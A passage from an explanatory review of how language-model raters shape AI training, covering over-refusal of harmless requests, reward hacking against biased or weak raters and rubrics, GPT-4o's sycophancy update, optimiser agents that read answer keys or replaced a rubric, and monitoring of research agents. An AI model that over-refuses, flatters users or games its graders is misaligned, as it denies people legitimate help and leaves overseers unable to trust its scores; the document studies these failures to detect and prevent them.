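| Medium | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Large | 1.5% | 0.3% |

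The smaller raters made most of their mistakes on safe requests. Chatbots trained with larger raters refused fewer of these requests and were about as safe, so rating errors probably caused some of the refusals. The experiment does not fully isolate false rejections, because a wrong ranking could involve a fault other than refusal, such as a judgmental tone. It also used models that are now old, and did not test whether errors in one category spread to similar requests.

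### Safe completions

OpenAI later changed what its safety training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method it used for GPT-5. The earlier approach taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on the user's apparent intent. The new one scores the reply itself for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, each between 0 and 1. The reward is

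r = h × s.

A seriously unsafe reply gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A flat refusal also gets a low reward because it is unhelpful. When a full answer would break the policy, the model can get a good reward by explaining why and offering a safe alternative.

A badly calibrated safety score can still make the formula reward the worse answer. Suppose the paracetamol answer deserves h = 1 and s = 1, but the rater gives it s = 0.4, so its reward is 0.4. A referral to a pharmacist with h = 0.5 and s = 1 earns 0.5, so training favours the referral. With the correct safety score, the paracetamol answer would have earned 1.

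Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. People compared the versions' replies to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30%.

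This is good evidence that the training objective affects how useful a model is, but not that rating errors caused the earlier refusals, because the experiment changed which replies the reward favoured and did not vary the rater's accuracy. Automatic ratings showed the largest gain in helpfulness on malicious requests, where the new model offered safe alternatives instead of flatly refusing, and a small gain on harmless requests. OpenAI had also revised its policy on illicit behaviour to allow more general information, so some earlier refusals may have correctly followed the old rules.

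### Changing the source of the safety labels

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, compared two methods of labelling the pairs of answers used to train a model, keeping the trained model the same. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B identified features of each request and answer, such as the subject, whether the user wanted instructions and whether the answer was a refusal. Eight handwritten rules then determined which answer was better. In the second, the same Llama model chose the better answer directly.

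Over five training runs, the model trained with the rule-based labels refused an average of 40.8% of 1,319 harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. It also refused 85.0% of 655 toxic requests. The study did not establish that the labels were correct, so we can't tell whether rating errors caused the unnecessary refusals. The comparison of the two methods is also limited because the rule-based method selected all the pairs.

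The rules can also produce false rejections when Llama identifies every feature of a request correctly. Suppose a student asks how to carry out a titration, and Llama correctly files the request under chemistry and biology. Because the subject counts as sensitive and the student wants a method, the rules classify a useful answer as "harmful compliance" and a refusal as justified. The training label would then favour the refusal. Errors like this occur on a recognisable kind of question, as the errors about former capitals did.

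### Over-refusal without rating errors

A model can also learn to refuse harmless requests even when every training label is correct. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), models trained to refuse toxic requests became safer but also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked toxic. The study found that training on a toxic request strongly affected how the models internally handled similar requests, so refusals spread to harmless ones.

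*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly found that models were more likely to refuse harmless requests whose meaning was close to features they had learned to associate with refusal. Adding harmless training examples with similar features reduced these refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) adds another possible cause. It separated the refusal statement in training answers from the explanation that followed, and found that the statement itself contributed substantially to false refusals.

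A high rate of over-refusal is therefore weak evidence that a rater's errors caused it. To separate the causes, researchers could train models on the same requests with the same number of false rejections, placing the errors on one kind of harmless request in some runs and scattering them at random in others. None of these safety studies ran this comparison.

Developers can still look for the pattern that Yue and Vance found. The researchers recommend giving the rater known good answers before training and counting its rejections by kind of question. After training, developers should count the model's refusals the same way. The developer of a medical chatbot, for example, could count refusals separately for questions about doses, side effects and drug interactions, since a low overall refusal rate could hide that the chatbot has stopped answering one of these kinds of question.

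## Training experiments: when raters reward bad answers

Yue and Vance found that training with a strict rater can make a model withhold answers it could have given correctly, while training with a lenient one can make it answer almost everything. Training can also make a model give more of the bad answers its rater accepts, so the reward rises but the answers get no better. This is called reward hacking. Training can exploit the same weaknesses as text deliberately written to fool a rater, even when nobody intends it to.

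### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a rater's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise varies at random from one rating to the next. Bias is the amount a rater consistently adds to or subtracts from a score for features unrelated to quality, such as padding.

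Suppose two answers have true qualities of 0.8 and 0.6. The worse one ends with a sentence calling it thorough and accurate, and the rater adds 0.3 for this, so the answers score 0.8 and 0.9 on average. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the better answer still scores higher about 36% of the time when the rater scores each answer once. Averaging 100 ratings of each answer would remove nearly all the noise but none of the bias, so the better answer would score higher only about once in 5,000 comparisons.

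Training makes the problem worse. Random errors raise the scores of different answers each time, so their effects largely cancel over many updates, whereas the bonus for self-praise always rewards the same behaviour. As the model praises itself more often, the average bias in the scores it receives rises, even though the rater hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls.

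Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this process for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality and optimised answers against other "proxy" reward models. As the trained model moved further from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. They called this overoptimisation. Larger trained models did better overall but overoptimised about as much as smaller ones.

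Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the start, so stopping earlier might have worked as well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias later developed a formula that accounts for how much preference data was used to train the proxy. It fits their experiments closely, but like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model as the standard of quality.

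### Biases introduced on purpose

Ordinary raters have several biases, and nobody can observe an answer's true quality directly. Wang and colleagues therefore added one known bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction following and on health questions. A larger Qwen model scored each answer against a rubric, then checked separately for one feature: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. Answers with the feature got a bonus of 0.5. The researchers used the score without the bonus as a proxy for true quality, although it could have its own biases.

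In six of the eight combinations of task and bias, the model learned to collect the bonus while the rest of its score stalled or fell. In the other two, the rewarded feature may have been too rare for the model to discover. The table gives the training step at which the full score and the score without the bonus clearly diverged. It also gives an odds ratio for the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

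| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which the scores parted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both tasks, the model exploited a bias sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers. Rewarding good answers would then also make the feature more common, giving the model more chances to earn the bonus. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only six runs with one small model.

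Some models ended up worse than before training. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, one model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus for self-praise, and 36.1 after training with the bonus.

Another LLM rater could miss such damage. The model that learned to praise itself while training on instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a separate instruction test. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM rater compares answers, its score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's rater may also favor the hacked answers.

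### Which flaw a model exploits first

A developer who finds several flaws in a rater needs to know which ones a model will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) proposes a measure called exposure, which is how often the starting model produces a flawed pattern multiplied by how often the rater accepts it.

Suppose training uses 256 answers per step. The model gives one kind of empty answer 4% of the time, and the rater accepts 30% of these, so about three earn a reward at each step. It gives another kind 0.3% of the time, and the rater accepts 90% of those, so an average of about 0.7 earn a reward at each step. The model will probably learn to exploit the first kind sooner, although the rater is much worse at rejecting the second.

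Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered maths questions. The raters saw both the model's answer and the correct one. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model matched any of the 14 flawed patterns under study, too few for the model to learn from. So the researchers mixed the patterns into earlier training examples at controlled rates and calculated exposure before reinforcement learning began.

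The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The false-accept rate alone identified the first pattern in six of these runs, and how often the model produced each pattern identified it in two. In six further runs, the researchers chose two patterns so that exposure and one of its two factors disagreed about which the model would exploit first. Exposure was right in all six. However, it predicts only the first pattern, and another sometimes took over later.

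Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method compares each answer's reward with the rewards of seven other answers to the same question. Early in training, the more easily fooled raters accepted roughly one answer in five to hard questions and nearly two in three to easy ones. An accepted bad answer therefore stood out more on a hard question, where it had about 2.6 times as much influence on training. A pattern that a rater accepted half the time would earn more than the average answer on hard questions but less on easy ones. The hard and easy questions also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

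A more accurate rater can also be easier to exploit. One rater was a version of another that had been given extra training in checking maths. It was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the original. But it accepted two of the flawed patterns over 60% of the time, while the original accepted them 13% and 37% of the time. On hard questions, models exploited the more accurate rater in all three runs and the original in one of three. Ordinary answers almost never contain these patterns, so a rater's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how often it will accept the patterns.

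### Errors that become more convincing

Those patterns contain no real attempt at the question, so a person would spot them at once. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied wrong answers that look like ordinary ones. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model answered primary-school maths questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made the model more likely to give the answers it had accepted and less likely to give those it had rejected. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low.

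Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the rater accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched an answer key, the rater's acceptance rate stayed flat and accuracy rose by three points. Training on the rater's verdicts therefore caused the rise in acceptance. The wrong answers the rater accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so the model had not simply learned to pad its answers.

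The pass-rate formula used to correct benchmark scores also limits how much a rater can overstate a model's accuracy. A rater can't pass more than 100% of answers, so a model with 20% accuracy can look at most 80 points better than it is. The observed gap was about 74 points. When Zhou let the model reason in full, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was nine points. A model is therefore most likely to learn convincing errors on questions it usually gets wrong, so good results on routine medical questions would not show how well a chatbot trained by an LLM rater answers difficult ones.

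### Stronger raters and panels

A stronger rater, or several raters from different companies, might catch such errors. Zhou had other raters mark the same model's answers before and after training. The panel in the table accepted an answer only if the Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma raters all accepted it.

| Rater | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
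| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Unanimous panel | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one run. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% after training. Even in this run, the panel did barely better than Llama alone. Zhou's explanation is that all the raters respond to how plausible an answer looks, so more plausible errors fool them all.

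Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. For a larger Qwen rater that had no part in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. Training had rewarded the model for exploiting errors that the panel's members shared.

It is less clear whether hacking depends on the rater's ability alone or on how much more capable it is than the trained model. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested both explanations with 12 pairings of raters and small models on primary-school maths. One comparison was between a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter rater and a 1.5-billion model with a 7-billion rater. The first pairing has the weaker rater but the wider capability gap. If the gap provided the protection, hacking should start no sooner in that pairing, but the rater's false-accept rate moved halfway from its initial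 value to 100% about 3.5 times sooner.

Across the 12 pairings, hacking tended to end up deeper when the rater was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (correlation −0.69). The correlation for the gap was −0.30, but 12 pairings are too few to show that the two correlations differ. Rater size also didn't reliably predict hacking across model families. Among raters with seven or eight billion parameters, the false-accept rate rose 37% of the way from its starting value to 100% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo. Only one pairing had a rater smaller than the trained model, and that rater solved the problems about as well as the model did, so the study provides little evidence about using a weak rater to train a much stronger model.

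A weak rater could do severe harm. With the smallest OLMo rater, the 0.5-billion model's accuracy on new questions fell from 33% to 2%, while the share of its answers that the rater accepted rose from 62% to 100%. With a 7-billion Qwen rater, accuracy stayed at 33%. No pairing improved average accuracy by more than four points at any stage. When the reward was based on correct answers instead of a rater's scores, the 1.5-billion model gained about five points, but the smaller model showed no clear gain, so the rater can't fully explain the smaller model's lack of progress.

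These raters' scores had also been calibrated on answers the models gave before reinforcement learning, but training then changed the models' answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that such scores should stay calibrated as the trained model changes, which is the difficult part. After 57 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen rater gave a score of 0.82 to a solution that was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A well-calibrated rater can make one such error, but its acceptance rate would not rise while accuracy stayed flat or fell.

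Raters that reason before scoring may help more. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with such raters scored well with a stronger reference rater, unlike models trained with raters that did not reason. But they earned those scores by learning to write answers that fooled the reference rater as well. According to *Checking the Checkers*, such answers won 89.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks.

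### Better rubrics

When a rater scores answers against a rubric, training can exploit the rater's mistakes in applying the criteria or important omissions in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini served as a weak rater and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. At each stage, the researchers took the criteria that the training rater had begun to count as met and calculated the share that three frontier models all judged unmet.

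With the weak rater, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In many of the errors, the rater gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. With the strong rater, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over time. On HealthBench, the model trained with the strong rater kept improving, while the model trained with the weak rater reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

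Using a strong rater in training did not make up for what the rubrics omitted. The three frontier models preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong rater on 85.8% of prompts when they compared answers using the rubrics, but they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

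The rubrics probably encouraged this result. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. A longer answer can include more of the rewarded content while also making more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model with rebalanced rubrics, so they have not shown that rebalancing would fix the problem. The final comparison also relies on language models, which may share biases.

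Language models often write the rubrics too. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question called for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. A generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%". An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying that the evidence gave no such probability scored 36.

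An attacking model looked for dishonest answers that a rubric would score at least as high as the honest one. Over 150 questions, it found one for 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which generator wrote them. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the lowest rate for any generator was 36%. Telling three of the generators to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced their rates on these questions from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36%, and 67% to 49%. The attacker found no such answer on any of the 45 questions when the rubrics were based on a detailed list of permitted and prohibited claims.

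The exact rates depend on which model checks the answers against the list of what counts as dishonest. For one set of 45 attacking answers, three models gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. The attacking model could also read the rubric, which a model in training usually can't. The study therefore shows that generated rubrics contain exploitable flaws, but not how often a model in ordinary training would find them.

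### Reference answers and independent solutions

Giving the rubric writer a reference answer may help. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. But a rater given a reference answer may not use it. Models exploited several of the raters in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, even though every rater had a reference answer. No model exploited xVerify, a small specialised checker that almost never accepted the flawed patterns.

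Without a reference answer, the rater can solve the question itself. Zhou told the Qwen rater to recompute each solution and reject it if uncertain, but the rater still accepted 72% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. A rater that solves the question independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This rater solved 93% of the questions, so its false-accept rate should be no more than about 7%. In 2023, including GPT-4's own solution in the prompt had also helped it reject wrong answers.

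Zhou then trained a model with a rater that solved each question without seeing the model's answer. After training, this rater still accepted none of the wrong answers in the test. The method prevented hacking, but the model's accuracy at maths barely changed.

The method also requires a rater that can solve the problem. In a programming test, Zhou had raters choose from 16 solutions and measured how far their acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate. Writing a solution first reduced the excess from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter rater, but increased it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter rater. Maths answers can be matched exactly, but medical advice has many acceptable wordings, and Zhou leaves extending the method to such answers for future work.

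### Audits before and during training

Developers can use exposure to check a rater and a model together before training, by sampling the model's answers, measuring how often known flaws appear, and testing how often the rater accepts them. This check cannot catch a flaw nobody has thought to look for. It also covers only the starting model, and Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns to make them common enough to exploit.

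Fixing the most exposed flaw may not give much protection either. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and in three of them they correctly predicted which pattern would win next. In the two runs where they blocked the original winner, the model exploited another pattern only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

Developers therefore also need to watch for hacking during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger rater from another model family to score the answers every 20 steps, and tracks how many criteria the training rater accepts but the stronger one rejects. This comparison would not reveal a bias that both raters share.

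Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second rater. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are with and without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked. The weak raters' own scores kept rising almost to the end, so they gave no sign that training should stop. But the check measures progress toward meeting the rubric, so it may not reveal that the rubric is bad.

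Wang and colleagues built a detector that searches training logs for signs of hacking. The detector is a language model with tools for comparing early and late answers. It is given the total scores but not told which bias the researchers added. Its best version detected hacking in all six runs in the comparison. Its estimate of when hacking began was within 16 steps of the reference point in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Every run contained hacking of a single strong bias, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise false alarms or how well it would find several weaker biases at once.

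## What laboratories and deployed systems have reported

Most of the training experiments used small models, and some used flaws that the researchers had planted. Company reports describe products and internal tools with flaws that nobody planted, so they can show that a problem got past the company's usual checks and reached users, which an experiment can't. But these reports rarely isolate a cause, because companies tend to change several things at once and have little reason to train a second version that differs in only one of them.

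### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

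According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

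A change in weights can have this effect even if no individual score changes. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan. A frank reply gets 0.9 from the primary reward and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

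Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations gave no cause for concern, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it measured some of the same things. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn more thumbs-up should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. Some voters in Chatbot Arena also favoured agreement when the user was wrong, so side-by-side preferences could reward sycophancy too. The automated evaluations might have been a more independent check, but none of those used to approve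 releases measured sycophancy.

The case is good evidence that a reward can make a widely used product worse while the usual measures look fine. It is much weaker evidence about LLM raters, because the added signal came from people and OpenAI does not say in either post whether a language model produced any part of the primary reward. OpenAI also does not claim to know which change was responsible. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change had looked beneficial individually.

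Restoring the old version removed all the changes together, so it couldn't separate their effects. To do that, OpenAI would have had to train one version with every change except the thumbs-up reward and another with only that reward added, then test both for sycophancy. Instead, it said it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, treating behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and giving more weight to testers' doubts when the figures look good.

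### Agents optimised against a rater

A developer can also optimise a system against a rater without changing any model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Wahi ran such loops for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality, and recorded eleven ways the scores misled the optimiser.

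In one early prototype, an optimiser was supposed to improve a rater that scored code from 1 to 5, but it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The rater then wrote prose with no scores in it, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every missing score. The average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder.

A constant score can beat a useful one on this measure. Suppose the reference scores for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a rater gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The rater has them in the right order but scores each one a point too high. Giving every program a 3 would halve the average error, to 0.5, but wouldn't show which programs are better. Subtracting a point from each of the rater's scores would remove the error entirely.

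Faults in the evaluation setup were as damaging. Agents whose real pass rate was 68% scored 100% by reading answer keys left in their working environment. In a compliance task, the software that loaded the human labels reversed some of them, and the optimiser deleted correct rules to match a wrong label.

Wahi concludes that an LLM rater should advise but not make the final decision. In his later design, a change must pass fixed checks even if an LLM reviewer approves it. The agent that proposes changes cannot apply them or see the test software. Some test cases are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score indicates cheating.

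These precautions address the failures Wahi describes, but several of them did not come from an LLM's judgment. Ordinary software supplied the default score of 3 and reversed the labels. An agent that can read the answer key will fool any grader that uses it. Fixed checks can also reject good work. One of Wahi's checks accepts an extracted passage if the words it shares with the human reviewer's passage make up at least half of the words that appear in either passage. If the reviewer marked 40 words and the agent returned only the 18 that mattered, the overlap would be 45% and the extraction would fail. Wahi saw correct extractions fail this way because they left out boilerplate.

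The design also depends on LLM raters for part of its evidence. The system keeps a change only if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall, and in the contract suites with free-form answers, an LLM decides which cases pass. Testing on separate held-out cases can reveal that the optimiser has memorised the training cases, but if the same rater scores both sets, exploiting a bias in the rater would raise both pass rates and go undetected.

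All of this is one practitioner's experience with his own systems, which used models from a single family. The ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, so in a suite of 17 one case moves the pass rate by about six points. Wahi also reports that he rewrote a rater's rubric over six rounds, that the rewriting soon stopped helping, and that only a constraint on the order of the rater's output gave a reliable gain. He tested this on 54 code directories, of which people had scored only 15. The other 39 were labelled by a language model tuned to match the human scores to within 0.3 points on average. Wahi acknowledges that this is the practice he argues against, and says the alternative was to have no benchmark. His account is most useful as a list of faults to look for, because each occurred in a working system, but it gives no estimate of how common they are elsewhere.

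### Checking a classifier against records

Companies also use language models to classify activity in their own products, and they can sometimes check the labels without human raters. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and assigned it to one of nine kinds of work. Anthropic then compared the labels with automatic records of whether any lines of code had changed. It found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained such changes.

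Checking labels against session records is better than asking a second model, because the records do not depend on how a transcript reads. But it catches only one kind of error. If 92 of 100 sessions labelled as coding contain code changes, the classifier may still have given other labels to many more sessions in which code changed. The records also can't establish purpose, such as whether a session that changed nothing was planning or analysis.

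According to Aigazine, researchers who checked Claude Opus 4.5's completed tasks on a benchmark of scientific work by hand raised its score by 17 points because the automatic grader had missed correct results. That grader may not have been a language model. The corrected score can be compared with other models' scores only if someone has checked their work by hand too.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

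In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its model, Claude. No automatic record of this share exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three measures that would let the public follow progress inside AI companies. The other two concern the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power.

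The Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI has no part in the work at AL0 and does it with no human involvement at AL5. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's own models rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages. They put under 1% of it at AL4 in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, they put more than 90% at AL3 or AL4 and none at AL5.

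The formula for a misreported pass rate applies here if a rating of AL4 counts as a "pass". Suppose the rater gave AL4 to all the work that deserved it and to 10% of the less automated work. A reported share of 26% would then mean a true share of about 18%. But at that error rate, the reported share in February would have been at least 10%, and it was under 1%. A constant rate of such errors therefore can't explain the rise.

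A changing error rate could account for some of it. By August, nearly two-thirds of the work had an AL3 rating, and AL3 differs from AL4 in how closely a person directed the task. Someone may give directions in a meeting that never appear in Slack. As more work falls near this boundary, the rater has more chances to put it on the wrong side, even if the rater doesn't change. A change of rating model between the two months could also move the boundary, as successive versions of the same model did when they marked Brazilian essays.

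A further doubt is that the raters are AI models judging AI-generated work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of this approach and the lack of a standard method. It is unclear whether any error in the Index overstates or understates Claude's role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers over its own when researchers tested raters for self-preference, but judging who led a project is a different task from choosing between answers.

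People's own estimates may be no better as a standard. Anthropic had earlier surveyed its staff about their use of its models. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In a stronger check, outside reviewers would rate a random sample of projects from the full records, including interviews, without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would have access to internal data and monitor measures such as this one.

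METR has since had extensive access to the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated a different quantity, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing at about twice their pace between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. That supports the view that AI's role has grown, but the same acceleration could occur with many different shares of work at AL4. Readers also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

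The accuracy of such measures matters because companies have promised to act on them, and a modest rating error can change the conclusion when a model is near a threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

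Outsiders have few alternatives to the companies' own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up work inside a company. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A company that chooses what to release can also choose the measure, the period and the rater.

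In August 2026, an automated monitor examined more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's research and engineering agents before they took effect and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system examined completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed about 50 of the most serious. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. People can't tell which by reviewing only flagged transcripts, because the missed cases are among those that nobody flagged. They would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

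### Google's advice on auditing raters

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM raters. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises the guidance in three parts.

1. **Stability:** have the rater score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
2. **Agreement with people:** compare the rater with human experts using chance-corrected measures, since a lenient rater can look accurate when most of the test items are good.
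3. **Several raters:** have separate raters score separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and compare at least two different models on the same output.

The first test is easy to run and can expose a bad rubric, but a rater can pass it by making the same mistake every time, as the small Qwen model in the study by Norman and colleagues did by consistently preferring one position. Wahi's prototype would also have passed with its default score of 3.

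*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as checkers of feedback. All recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time, but they agreed too readily, a common fault, and did worse on invalid feedback. Correcting for chance agreement would lower such a rater's score, but only its separate error rates on valid and invalid feedback would show that it was too lenient.

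Teams also need to plan how they collect the human labels they compare with a model's scores. In a post about Google's evaluation tools, the company's developers call human labels the gold standard but say they are slow and expensive. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated different ways of spending a labelling budget. They found that the usual three to five people per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the team balances the number of items and the number of people rating each one well.

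With a fixed number of ratings, a team testing a safety rater must choose between covering more answers and measuring human disagreement more precisely. With ten people per answer, 1,000 ratings cover 100 answers. If 5% of answers are unsafe, only about five of those will be unsafe, too few to estimate how often the model misses them. Three people per answer would bring the number of unsafe answers to about 17, but would show much less precisely where people disagree. In the simulations, using many items with few people each worked better for matching the majority verdict, while using fewer items with more people each worked better for representing disagreement. A team could also add answers it suspects are unsafe, provided it allows for this when calculating the overall rate.

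The third part has mixed support. Scoring criteria separately reduced self-preference in the models that favoured themselves most, so there is some reason to expect it to keep polished writing from raising a score for accuracy. Comparing models is less dependable. According to Lagonsin, Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice when evaluations get worse without immediate human review. A sudden disagreement would be a useful warning, but models could also keep agreeing only because they share an error, as the raters did when they rejected the same former capitals or accepted the same plausible wrong answers.

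In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, a post from Amazon, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to raters whose outputs are highly correlated. If two of three raters always return the same verdict, they decide every vote and the third has no effect. Counting the pair as one vote would produce a tie whenever the third rater disagrees, and a person could then review the case. But two good raters will also agree often, because both are usually right. To tell whether raters agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes, a team needs some answers whose correct verdict it already knows.

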